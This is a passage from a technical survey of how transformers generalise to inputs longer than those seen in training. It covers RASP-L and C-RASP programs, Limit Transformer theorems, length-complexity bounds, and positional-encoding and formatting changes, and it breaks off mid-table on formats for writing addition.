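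The conjecture is based on a simple model of training, in which a transformer learns the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. This amounts to choosing the first program that fits from Gold's list, with the list ordered by program length.

Their main example is the counting task described earlier, whose three-step algorithm has a short RASP-L program. Networks trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on counts of 100. Those trained on counts of up to 60 or more stayed almost perfect up to 150, the longest length tested. The endpoints in training ranged from 0 to 155, so training covered every number and its successor, and only the length of the count was new. When all the training counts had the same length, the networks did not generalise at all. The diversity condition would suggest this result, because a rule that stops after a fixed number of outputs also fits such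 data.

Zhou and colleagues tested seven tasks. They packed several examples into each training context and shifted them at random, so that training updated the vector for every position.

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | Almost perfect at 100 after training up to 50 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median of 50% at 60 after training up to 10 |
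| Copying without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sorting | Yes, one line | High at 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copying strings of two symbols | None found | Fails |
| Addition | None found | At chance with five or more extra tokens |
| Parity | None found | At chance with five or more extra tokens |

The split is clear, though some of the successes are modest. Copying, for example, extended by only ten symbols. The 50% result for finding the most frequent symbol is more impressive than it sounds, because the alphabet had 52 symbols and the test strings were six times as long as any in training.

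A match across seven tasks could be a coincidence, or the explanation could have been fitted to results that were already known. Zhou and colleagues therefore rewrote addition and parity so that short programs could solve them, and the networks then generalised. This is better evidence because the prediction came before the result.

Zhou and colleagues describe the conjecture as a claim about behaviour. It predicts which tasks a transformer will generalise on, but not that its weights will resemble a compiled RASP-L program. Finding the shortest program for a set of examples is probably intractable, so nobody can check in advance whether the data are diverse enough. Because RASP-L has no complete formal definition, "none found" in the table means only that they could not write a program.

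### Simplicity depends on the network

In 2023 Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proposed a different order of preference, in which transformers learn the function of lowest degree that fits the training data. Any function of bits can be written as a polynomial, and its degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together in one term. The AND of two bits is *x*₁*x*₂, which has degree 2, and the AND of 20 bits has degree 20.

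Zhou and colleagues found a case where the two accounts disagree. The task was to compute the AND of 20 bits, which is 1 only if every bit is 1. In training, half the strings were all ones, and the other half had a single 0 somewhere in the first 15 places. The last five bits were always 1. The polynomial of lowest degree that fits these examples is

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₅ − 14,

which has degree 1 and ignores the last five bits. On a string whose only 0 is among those five, it gives 1, which is wrong. The trained transformer got every such string right.

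RASP-L predicts this success because one line can compute the AND of the whole string by looking for a 0 at any earlier position. Ignoring the last five bits would take extra instructions without improving the fit. Marcus's copying network failed in nearly the same situation, where the last bit never varied in training. Each of its inputs had separate weights, so ignoring one required nothing extra. The same training data can therefore favour different rules in different networks, and a measure of simplicity that leaves out the network's design cannot account for the difference.

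One example does not refute the minimum-degree account. Zhou and colleagues point out that neither account claims to apply in every setting.

### A theorem about an idealised learner

Huang and colleagues turned the conjecture into a theorem by replacing training with an idealised learner. For each context size *n*, this learner considers all transformers that accept inputs of up to *n* symbols. It keeps those that are right on every input of length up to *n*/2; call this set *U*ₙ. From *U*ₙ it picks a transformer *T*ₙ whose penalty *R* is nearly the lowest possible:

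*R*(*T*ₙ) ≤ 1/*n* + inf *R*(*T*), where *T* ranges over *U*ₙ.

Here "inf" is the greatest lower bound. The allowance of 1/*n* is needed because there may be no transformer that reaches the bound exactly. *T*ₙ has fitted every input up to half its context length, and the theorem concerns whether it is also right on longer inputs, up to the full context length.

The penalty measures simplicity. It adds up the number of layers and heads, the number of bits of precision, the size and rank of the weight matrices, and a term for positions. The position term squares the part of each attention score that comes from positions alone, then sums over all heads and distances. This discourages a head from attending to a symbol merely because it is, say, 80 places back, when nothing in training required it. The penalty does not include the number of entries in each vector.

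These transformers learn a vector for each position, so a longer context needs a larger network, and no single network covers every length. To reason about all these networks together, Huang and colleagues introduced the *Limit Transformer*, a mathematical object that nobody trains or runs. It accepts inputs of any length, and its weights have fixed precision. Its attention score between positions *j* and *i* is the usual score plus a number φ(*j*, *i*) that depends only on the two positions.

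The theorem concerns Limit Transformers that are *periodic*, meaning that their positional encodings repeat after a fixed number of positions, and *local*, meaning that φ depends only on the distance between two positions and is zero beyond some fixed distance. Such a Limit Transformer can use the fact that a position is even, or that one symbol comes just before another, but not that a symbol is the 37th.

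For any task *f*, the theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

1. A single periodic and local Limit Transformer computes *f* at every length.
2. In every run of the learner, the penalties *R*(*T*ₙ) stay below some fixed bound, and there is a length *N*₀ such that for every *m* > *N*₀, *T*ₘ is right on all inputs of length up to *m*.

The proof that the first condition leads to the second resembles Gold's method with a finite list. The learner produces infinitely many transformers, but because the penalty stays bounded, they correspond to only finitely many Limit Transformers. Each Limit Transformer is either correct at every length or first makes a mistake at some particular length. Once the training inputs are long enough to reveal all of these first mistakes, only the correct Limit Transformers remain.

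If no such Limit Transformer exists, any transformers that compute *f* on longer and longer inputs have penalties that grow without bound. The learner might still happen to generalise from *n*/2 to *n*, but Huang and colleagues proved that it will keep failing if the tests become long enough compared with the training inputs.

The guarantee does not cover addition in its usual format. Suppose we cut an input of 2*N* symbols in half. To compute everything in the second half, a periodic and local Limit Transformer uses only some information about the first half, essentially counts and sums, which grows as the logarithm of *N*. Copying an arbitrary string of *N* symbols requires information that grows in proportion to *N*. Addition is at least as hard as copying, because adding 0 to a number amounts to copying it.

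### A program in C-RASP

Constructing a Limit Transformer by hand is awkward, so Huang and colleagues extended C-RASP, the counting language mentioned earlier, and proved that every program in their version has an equivalent Limit Transformer. Writing a program for a task in this language is therefore enough to show that the guarantee applies to the task.

A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position, count the positions so far where some statement is true, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine statements with "and", "or" and "not". The following program, adapted from one by Huang and colleagues, accepts strings of balanced brackets nested at most four deep. It computes these values at every position:

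1. *Opened*: the number of opening brackets so far.
2. *Closed*: the number of closing brackets so far.
3. *Fault*: true if *closed* is greater than *opened*, or if *opened* − *closed* is greater than 4.
4. *Faults*: the number of positions so far where *fault* is true.
5. *Accept*: true if *faults* is 0 and *opened* equals *closed*.

The answer is the value of *accept* at the last position. On the string (()()) the program runs as follows.

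| Symbol | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fault | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Faults | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the end, both bracket counts are 3 and there are no faults, so the program accepts. The string ((((())))) is also balanced, but its brackets are nested five deep.

| Symbol | ( | ( | ( | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ) | ) |
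|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fault | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Faults | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bracket counts are equal at the end, but the total still includes the fault at the fifth symbol, so the program rejects the string. Nothing in the program depends on the length of the input. A transformer can run it with averaging heads like the one described earlier, because comparing two averages over the same positions gives the same result as comparing the counts.

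Comparisons of this kind cannot tell odd from even. If a program ignores positions and its input is all ones, the two sides of each comparison grow along straight lines as the input gets longer. Each pair of lines crosses at most once, so beyond some length the program's answer stops changing, but parity changes with every extra 1. A program that could also check whether the last position is even would get these inputs right. But that check no longer helps when the ones are separated by equal runs of zeros, chosen so that every 1 has the same periodic and local surroundings. Huang and colleagues used this argument to prove that no C-RASP program computes parity.

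The theory closely matches experiments. Of the 17 finite-state tasks described earlier, transformers generalised on 13. Huang and colleagues wrote C-RASP programs for those 13 and proved that the other four have none. The networks generalised on brackets nested up to 12 deep but failed to keep track of the last letter other than *e*, which takes one bit of memory. The effect of positional encodings also matched the theory. Copying without repeated symbols needs access to the preceding symbol, and transformers generalised on this task when they had learned positional encodings but not when they had none.

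Huang and colleagues left open whether Limit Transformers can do more than C-RASP programs. They proved that no periodic and local Limit Transformer can do addition or copy arbitrary strings, but their proof for parity covers only C-RASP programs.

### Deciding which finite-state tasks qualify

Until 2026, deciding whether a task was in C-RASP required a handwritten program or a separate proof. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, gave an algorithm that decides this for every *regular language*, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. The algorithm covers C-RASP without positional information.

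The algorithm works on the machine's *syntactic monoid*, the set of effects that a string can have on the machine's state. For parity, there are two effects, keeping the state and flipping it. The running time is polynomial in the number of effects, but a machine with *k* states can have up to *k*ᵏ of them.

The algorithm tries to rebuild the machine out of counters. At each stage it looks for a counter whose total stays within fixed bounds and that gives new information about the machine's state. The language is in C-RASP if the counters eventually determine the state, and not if the algorithm runs out of useful counters first. Counters whose totals grow without limit do not help, because a program can only compare a total with a threshold, and all large totals are on the same side of it.

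Training on short inputs can give different results for two languages that look almost alike. Strings in the first language are made from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, and strings in the second from *ab* and *aabb*. One counter can keep a running total, going up by 1 for each *a* and down by 1 for each *b*. In the first language, *ab* takes the total above 0 and *bbaa* takes it below 0. A second counter can then track each *bbaa*, going up by 1 when the total reaches −2 and down by 1 when the total rises back to 0. This second counter is always 0 or 1 in a valid string, but it reaches 2 in the invalid string *bbabaa*.

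In the second language, both blocks take the total above 0. A counter that goes up when the total reaches 2 and down when it returns to 0 drifts with every *ab*, so it no longer shows whether the current block has already reached 2. Only the first language has a C-RASP program, and Yang and colleagues report that length generalisation can differ sharply between the two.

They also proved that a regular language is in C-RASP exactly when one can build it from bracket counters of limited depth, like the one above, with each counter reading the states of the previous ones. The classical theory of finite-state machines instead builds them from memory cells that new symbols can overwrite and components whose steps one can always undo, such as wrap-around counters. C-RASP can express neither kind. The shallow shortcuts that Liu and colleagues proved to exist rely on both, which helps explain why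 their transformers fitted strings of 100 symbols but failed on longer ones.

Yang and colleagues tested the predictions on 125 regular languages. For each language, they trained a set of transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The transformers had no positional encodings and had to give the machine's state after every symbol. A separator followed each symbol so that they could not simply read off the latest one. Accuracy stayed close to perfect well beyond the training lengths for languages in C-RASP but collapsed soon after them for the others. The pattern held with ten times as much training data, and on a harder set of 50 languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

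These results conflict with an earlier suggestion by Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell (2025) that transformers fail on every language whose machine can return to a state after leaving it, which would rule out even the bracket task. Yang and colleagues note that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages on which the two views differ. Li and Cotterell also trained their networks to classify whole strings as valid or invalid. Predicting the state after every symbol gives a network much more guidance, so the existence of a C-RASP program may predict success less reliably when training supplies only the final answer.

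### Whether pretraining changes the predictions

The networks in these experiments started from random weights. A large language model has already trained on a lot of text, which might change the order in which it learns rules. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this on retrieval and copying in *Born a Transformer*.

In the retrieval tasks, the model receives a sequence and a query symbol, and has to return the neighbour of that symbol. In the sequence *k* 7 *m* 7 *p*, for example, the right neighbour of the first 7 is *m*, and the right neighbour of the last 7 is *p*. C-RASP has programs for the first occurrence, because a program can mark the position where the count of a symbol reaches 1. It has none for the last occurrence, which is as hard as remembering the last letter other than *e*. It has a program for copying only when symbols cannot repeat. In theory, left neighbours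 are as easy to retrieve as right ones, and copying backwards is as easy as copying forwards.

Veitsman and colleagues first gave the tasks to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using prompts with worked examples and strings of 10 to 50 symbols. The results did not match the theory. The models were consistently better at retrieving right neighbours than left ones and at copying forward than backward. They copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, even though that task has no program, and did poorly at retrieving the neighbour of a symbol's first occurrence, which does have one.

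These strings were short, however, and the theory concerns inputs longer than those in training. In a second test, the models copied paragraphs of random Lorem Ipsum text, each about 500 tokens long. Almost every error began at an ambiguous token, meaning one that is followed by different tokens in different places, which is where copying by matching fails. The analysis excluded copies much longer or shorter than the original, so it shows where errors begin in copies of about the right length but not how often copying fails. The models date from 2024, but the results from Wen and colleagues described earlier show that GPT-5.5 and other 2026 models still have trouble with long repetitive strings.

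The third test was the closest to the theory. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights on inputs of up to 100 symbols, then tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. It was perfect on all six tasks that have C-RASP programs and became less accurate on all four that do not. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. So pretraining had affected which tasks this model did well from a prompt, but not which ones it could learn to do on longer inputs. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned only this one model, which is small by current standards, and they leave open whether the limits matter in practice for a model whose training already includes very long inputs.

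### From the idealised learner to gradient descent

The learner in the theorem trains differently from any real network. It sees every input up to half its context length, and there are about 10¹⁵ bit strings of length 50 alone. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained saw about 8,000 strings per language in the main experiment. The learner also searches all possible transformers for one that fits its examples perfectly and has almost the lowest penalty, whereas gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time and may not reach such a transformer.

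Ordinary training may still have some of the same effects as the penalty. Huang and colleagues show that when the vectors are long, random starting values make the position-only part of the attention scores small. Little in training would increase it for distances that never occur, so it should stay small there, much as one term of the penalty requires. The preference for fewer layers and heads comes partly from the experimenters, who choose the size of the network. Huang and colleagues tried settings in order of increasing complexity, and Yang and colleagues chose the smallest network when several did equally well.

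The way both groups selected networks also affects what their successes show. Huang and colleagues searched for settings that worked on inputs of up to 100 symbols, twice the training length, before measuring accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. For each language, Yang and colleagues chose the settings that did best on the longest strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starts to find five networks that were perfect on short strings, and their main results show the best of the five. The existence of a C-RASP program for a language is therefore good evidence that some transformer will learn to generalise on it, but weaker evidence that the first one somebody trains will do so. The failures are more convincing, because the same search found no network that generalised on the languages outside C-RASP.

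The theorem also gives no value for *N*₀, the length beyond which the learner is always right. Training on strings of up to 50 symbols was enough for the C-RASP languages in these experiments, but the proof does not show why, and another task with an equally short program might need much longer strings.

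## How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem would still be true if the training inputs had to be a trillion symbols long. In that case, every model trained on inputs of 50 or 500 symbols would fail to generalise to longer inputs. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, raise this problem for Gold's theory in general and ask how the required length depends on the complexity of the rule being learned.

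### Rules that agree on short strings

Majority accepts a bit string if more than half of its bits are ones, and a stricter rule requires more than 3/5. The table gives the smallest number of ones each rule accepts at each length.

| Length of the string | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| More than 3/5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The two rules agree on all 31 strings of up to four bits. They first differ at five bits, on strings with exactly three ones, such as 10110. If the stricter rule used 50/99 instead of 3/5, the two rules would first differ at 99 bits, and a learner given the answers for every string of up to 98 bits could not tell which rule had produced them.

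*Length complexity* is the input length up to which a learner needs examples to single out the right rule among all rules of a given size. If *F*(*c*) is the set of rules of size at most *c*, its length complexity is

*N*(*c*) = min {*n* : any two different rules in *F*(*c*) disagree on some string of length at most *n*}.

Size can mean the number of states in a machine, the largest constant in a formula or the length of a program. For finite-state machines with up to *c* states, Chen and colleagues show that strings of up to 2*c* − 2 symbols are enough. The usual argument is to pool the states of two such machines, sort them into accepting and rejecting groups, and then split the groups according to what happens after one more symbol, two more, and so on. Once a round produces no splits, no later round will, and two groups can split at most 2*c* − 2 times before each of the 2*c* states is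 in its own group.

Parity and the rule "at least one 1" both need two states. They agree on 0 and 1 but differ on 11, so two-bit strings separate them, as the bound requires. A learner that chooses among two-state machines can identify parity from two-bit strings, but transformers trained on 50-bit strings fail to. The length needed depends on the task, which rules the learner considers and how it ranks them.

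### The simplest rule that fits

Chen and colleagues study a learner that receives the correct answer for every string up to some length and returns the simplest rule that fits. This is Gold's method with the candidates listed in order of size. Suppose the size of a rule is its largest constant. Majority is the rule 2 × ones − length > 0, and a stricter rule is 5 × ones − 3 × length > 0. The two rules give the same answers on all strings of up to four bits, so a learner trained on those strings returns a rule with smaller constants than the stricter rule, even if the stricter rule is the true one.

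This learner needs strings of length *N*(*c*) to guarantee success on all rules of size up to *c*, and no learner can do so with shorter ones. If the strings are shorter, at least two of these rules fit the same examples, and a learner that picks one is wrong when the other is true. Once the strings reach length *N*(*c*), every incorrect rule no larger than the true one fails on at least one example.

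Like Huang and colleagues' idealised learner, this one could not exist in practice. Even finding the smallest finite-state machine that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Collecting the data would also be impossible. A machine that tracks the order of five items has 120 states, one for each ordering, so strings of up to 238 symbols would be enough to identify it. But there are about 10⁷² such strings even with an alphabet of only two symbols.

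If this learner knew that the true rule had size at most *c* and could calculate *N*(*c*), or any number above it, it could stop at the calculated length. Unlike Gold's learner, it would then be certain that its answer was final.

### Bounds for counting programs

Such a calculation is possible for the simplest C-RASP programs. A one-layer program, in the form Chen and colleagues study, accepts a bit string if

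*a* × ones − *b* × length − *d* > 0,

where the constants are whole numbers between −*T* and *T*, and *a* is positive. A training length proportional to *T*² is enough. When *d* is 0, each program compares the share of ones with a fraction *b*/*a*. Two different fractions with denominators up to *T* are at least 1/*T*² apart. In a string of *T*² bits, the share of ones moves in steps of 1/*T*², so some string of that length has a share that one program accepts and the other rejects.

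Their two-layer programs begin with *K* tests, each of which checks at every position whether the share of ones so far exceeds some fraction. The second layer counts how often each test succeeded and compares a weighted total with a threshold. The sufficient length is now *T* to a power that grows in proportion to *K*. The proof represents a string as a path that moves one step to the right for each bit and one step up for each 1. Each fraction is a straight line from the origin. If two programs differ, they disagree on a region of possible paths. When the constants are small, that region cannot be too small, so a fairly short string falls inside it. Chen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that some tasks need a length of about *T*ᴷ.

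The first-layer tests in these two-layer programs contain no fixed constants, so they cannot check whether the number of open brackets exceeds 4, as the bracket program in the previous section did. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang and colleagues prove that no program of this kind recognises balanced brackets up to any fixed depth. The path of such a string stays close to the diagonal, while every other line through the origin moves away from the diagonal. Past some length, the test results therefore stop changing, and the program cannot detect one bracket too many. Chen and colleagues had listed programs with constants and programs with three layers as open problems.

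### From a bound to a test of equivalence

Chen and colleagues also proved that a computable bound exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, meaning they give the same answer on every string. If we can compute a number at least as large as *N*(*c*), we can compare two programs of size at most *c* by running both on every string up to that length. If the programs agree on all of these strings, they are equivalent.

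Conversely, given an algorithm for equivalence, one can compute *N*(*c*). One lists all the programs of size at most *c*, checks every pair, and finds the shortest string on which each non-equivalent pair differs. The length of the longest of these strings gives *N*(*c*).

Context-free grammars are commonly used to describe the syntax of programming languages. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of these grammars, whether the two generate the same strings. Gold's learner will still find the right grammar eventually, but nobody can compute in advance how long the examples must be.

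### Equations written as strings

Yang and colleagues proved that C-RASP has the same problem, even with only two layers. Their proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues show how to turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution.

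First, one breaks the equation into small ones of the forms *x* = *c*, *x* + *y* = *z* and *x* × *y* = *z*. Each variable becomes a letter, and its value is the number of times the letter occurs. The first two forms are easy, because C-RASP can add counts and compare them. It cannot multiply counts, so the string itself has to be laid out in a way that makes the multiplication visible. With the helper letters *Y* and *Z*, the string for 2 × 3 = 6 is

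xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The example string contains two *x*'s, three *y*'s and six *z*'s (the spaces are only for the reader). The program has to check that every block has as many *z*'s as the whole string has *x*'s, but it has access only to running totals. The helper letters make this possible by bringing the difference between the counts of *z* and *Z* back to zero at the end of each block.

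| Position | x so far | z so far | Z so far | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First y | 2 | 2 | 0 | z − Z = x |
| First Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | z = Z |
| Second y | 2 | 4 | 2 | z − Z = x |
| Second Y | 2 | 4 | 4 | z = Z |
| Third y | 2 | 6 | 4 | z − Z = x |
| Third Y | 2 | 6 | 6 | z = Z |

Further comparisons make *y* and *Y* alternate and keep the other letters in their places. The full program joins the strings for all the small equations, with a separator between them, and checks that each variable has the same count throughout.

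An algorithm for equivalence could compare this program with one that rejects every string. The two are equivalent exactly when the equation has no solution, and no algorithm can decide for all equations whether a solution exists. So no algorithm can decide equivalence for C-RASP, and there is no computable bound on C-RASP's length complexity.

Yang and colleagues give the example *x*⁴ + *y*⁴ + *z*⁴ = *w*⁴. Euler conjectured that it has no solution in positive whole numbers, but it does, and the smallest has *w* = 422,481. A program built for this equation, with a check that no variable is zero, would be short, but the shortest string it accepts must contain *w*⁴ copies of some letter, which is more than 3 × 10²². On any shorter string, it gives the same answer as a program that rejects every string.

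### What the impossibility covers

*N*(*c*) is finite for every *c*, but the theorem means that no algorithm can compute an upper limit for it from *c* alone, so it must outgrow every computable function. The result holds for any learner, even one with unlimited time that is trained on every string up to the chosen length. It also applies to transformers with two or more layers, if they do not round numbers in the attention calculation.

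However, the theorem describes the worst case. The hardest pair of programs of each size determines *N*(*c*), and the pairs in the proof encode equations that nobody would use as a training task. An ordinary task can have a short program that a learner identifies from short strings, and transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols handled bounded brackets at much greater lengths. The theorem also requires exact learning, so a network that made its first mistake on a string of 10²² symbols would count as a failure, even though no user would ever notice the mistake.

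Yang and colleagues suggest that trained transformers generalise only partially in part because learning the general procedure requires very long strings. That may be so, but it is not the most likely reason on simple tasks. The constants for majority are no larger than 2, so the ideal learner would need only very short strings. If a network trained on strings of 50 symbols still gets majority wrong at some greater length, a better explanation is that gradient descent differs from the ideal learner.

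### The bound for fixed precision

Yang and colleagues obtained a computable bound by also rounding the attention weights to a fixed number of bits. Such a transformer can count only up to some threshold. It can check whether an input contains at least five *a*'s, but it cannot compare two counts that grow without limit, so it cannot compute majority on inputs of every length.

For these transformers, the length complexity is at most exponential in a polynomial of the precision, the width and the number of layers. The proof rewrites each count as a chain of statements about earlier symbols. For example, "at least three *a*'s" becomes "an *a* preceded by an *a* that is itself preceded by an *a*". The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original program, but if it accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most polynomial in the formula's length.

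In the worst case, the required input length grows exponentially with the length of the program. A program that accepts only the string of exactly one million *a*'s is short, because one million takes 20 binary digits to write. Compare it with a program that rejects every string. The two give the same answer on all strings of up to 999,999 symbols. Each extra binary digit in the first program can double the length at which they first differ.

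### Close agreement instead of exact agreement

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, require only approximate learning, not exact learning. They consider two Limit Transformers whose outputs differ by at most ε on all strings up to length *N*, and calculate how large *N* must be for the outputs to differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on every longer string.

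Their argument is that a short string can stand in for a long one. An averaging head gives 0.6 for 10110 and also for a string of 1,000 bits with 600 ones. If every long string has a short substitute on which both transformers behave almost as they do on the original, then agreement on short strings carries over. For one layer, the required length is at most of the order of

max {2^(*p*/γ), *L*²Δ⁷*S*⁶τ²/ε²}.

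Here *p* is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. *L* measures the size of the weights, Δ is the number of positions after which the positional encodings repeat, *S* is the number of different symbols, and τ is the greatest distance at which relative position matters. The first term is the length beyond which rounding removes every position except those with the highest score. With 16 bits of precision, this length is 65,536 for a gap of 1 and over four billion for a gap of 1/2. Halving the permitted error quadruples the second term.

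These are upper limits, and networks may need far shorter training strings in practice. Izzo and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to average the bits at every *p*-th position, where *p* is now the spacing. As the test strings got longer, the error rose and then levelled off. It levelled off at a lower value when the training strings were longer, and at a higher value when the spacing was wider. The pattern was similar for two-layer transformers that had to predict a symbol from what followed earlier occurrences of the same context. The experiments support the direction of each effect but do not test the exponents.

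When error is averaged rather than measured in the worst case, the long strings must also resemble the short ones statistically. For example, if some symbols appear only in strings more than a million symbols long, a model can't learn how to handle them from shorter training strings.

Izzo and colleagues also give a bound for two layers, which appears to conflict with the impossibility result. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the bound's smoothness assumption, that a small change in the input to a feed-forward network causes only a limited change in its output. The program for multiplication has to distinguish equal counts from counts that differ by one, and in a long string the corresponding averages are almost identical. All known ways of running C-RASP on a transformer use an operation with a sudden jump, such as rounding or layer normalisation.

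### More strings or longer strings

Length complexity assumes that the learner receives every string up to some length, but real training uses a sample. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) derives bounds on the number of examples a transformer needs to learn a given C-RASP program. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) considers both the number of examples and their length, for transformers that round everything to fixed precision.

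A finite-state machine can track whether two such transformers have disagreed yet, and it never returns to a state after leaving it. If it can change state at most *C* times, any disagreement must appear on some string of at most *C* symbols. But a random string of exactly *C* symbols may reveal the disagreement only if every symbol is the right one. With *s* equally likely symbols, as few as one string in *s*ᶜ may do so. At length *s* × *C*, at least half of all strings contain enough useful symbols to reveal it. For *s* = 4 and *C* = 10, lengthening the strings from 10 symbols to 40 raises the guaranteed share that reveal the disagreement from about one in a million to more than half.

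The resulting bound on the error rate at any greater length has the form

error ≤ *B* / (*N* × *a*(*K*)),

where *N* is now the number of training strings, *K* is their maximum length and *a*(*K*) is the guaranteed share of informative strings. *B* depends on the size of the networks and the desired confidence. When *K* is below *C*, *a*(*K*) is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, however many strings there are. Just above *C*, a little extra length can replace a huge number of examples. Beyond about *s* × *C*, *a*(*K*) is already above one half, so further length can at most halve the bound.

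In one of the test tasks, the network reads random letters from a 15-letter alphabet and must report at every position whether all 15 have occurred yet. Only about three in a million 15-letter strings contain the whole alphabet, compared with 9% of 30-letter strings and about 80% of 62-letter ones. A training set of thousands of 15-letter strings might therefore contain no example where the answer is yes.

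Henry and colleagues trained ordinary 32-bit transformers on this task and two others. One was to detect whether a string of *a*'s and *b*'s had switched back and forth a given number of times, and the other was to list which symbols had already followed the current one. They tested the networks on strings five times as long as those in training, and counted a string as correct only if the network was right at every position it had to answer. For the same total number of training symbols, training on fewer, longer strings usually gave the best accuracy. Longer strings also supply more positions with a known answer, but the advantage remained when the researchers held the number of those positions fixed.

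Harder versions of each task needed longer strings and usually more of them, as the theory predicts. The size of the trained network had no consistent effect, although the bounds increase with network size. Henry and colleagues kept only the runs that fitted their training data perfectly, so the results do not show how often training succeeds. The bounds also do not give a usable number for a real network, because their constants become enormous at 32-bit precision.

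In all three tasks, the answer eventually stops changing as the input gets longer. For instance, once all 15 letters have appeared, the answer stays yes however long the string becomes. The same advice may not hold for addition or route-finding, where each increase in length requires more work. For example, training on very long routes made Tong and colleagues' network worse.

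## Changes to networks and training that extend the range

The simplest way to make a network handle longer inputs is to train it on them, but the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length, and users can always supply an input longer than any in training. Researchers have therefore tried to make networks trained on short inputs work on longer ones. They have changed how the network marks positions, how the problem is written, how many times the layers run, which intermediate steps the network writes, and what else it trains on. Most of these changes address one cause of failure, so they help a lot on some tasks and very little on others.

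### Familiar positions for longer inputs

*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) deals with unfamiliar positions by giving short training strings large position numbers. A string of five symbols would ordinarily have positions 1 to 5, but here it gets five random numbers between 1 and 2,048 in increasing order, such as 12, 340, 341, 1,107 and 1,950. Over many training steps the network is trained on the whole range, so a string of 500 symbols contains no new positions. The drawback is that the numbers show the order of the symbols but not how many symbols lie between any two.

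Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500, using the 15 tasks from Delétang and colleagues' comparison. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on average. Each score below is from the best of 30 runs with relative encodings.

| Task | Ordinary positions | Randomised positions | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the gap in a doubled string | 54.0% | 100% | 50% |
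| Reversing a string | 58.3% | 95.1% | 50% |
| Duplicating a string | 51.7% | 75.1% | 50% |
| Binary addition | 54.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| Parity | 51.8% | 52.2% | 50% |

Unfamiliar positions seem to have caused almost all the difficulty in reversing strings but only a small part of the difficulty in adding numbers. Performance on parity hardly changed, as one would expect if parity is hard because each bit's influence shrinks as the string grows.

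The designer has to choose the top of the range before training, and if it is far too high, each position appears too rarely for the network to learn it. Losing exact distances can also hurt performance. Rotary encodings, which many large language models use, rotate each query and key vector by an angle proportional to its position, so that the dot product of a query and a key depends on the distance between them. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, transformers with randomised rotary encodings scored 31.4% on a modular arithmetic task, compared with 76.0% for those with no positional encoding. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, draw positions from a continuous range instead of whole numbers. They report better results on longer inputs and on common-sense questions.

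Leaving out the positional encoding also removes the unfamiliar signals, and a transformer that reads from left to right can still work out the order of the symbols. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested this with inputs fixed at 256 tokens. The networks had to copy ten of the tokens after a delay. In training, the delay was 15 to 25 tokens. At other delays, networks with no encoding did best and networks with rotary encodings did worst. Every position in the test was familiar, so the rotary networks' difficulty was with new distances between positions. The networks received the correct earlier tokens at each step, so the test measures whether a network can find the right token, not whether it can finish a copy unaided.

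Leaving out the positional encoding is not enough for addition. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer without positional information cannot fully solve addition. The deeper transformers they trained without positional information did not generalise well to longer sums.

### Lining up the columns of a sum

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, divide addition into finding the right pair of digits and adding them with the carry. Adding a pair has only a few cases to learn, so they regard finding the right pair as the main obstacle. When networks trained on 10-digit sums failed on 11-digit ones, they often used digits adjacent to the correct ones.

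Researchers can make both jobs easier by changing how they write the sum. The table shows the sum worked by hand at the start, 4,758 + 2,316 = 7,074, in four formats.

| Format | Text of the sum |
|---|---|
| Usual order | 4758+2316=7074 |
| Reversed digits | 8574+6132=4707 |
| Index hints | a4b7c5d8+a2b3c1d6=a7b0c7d4 |
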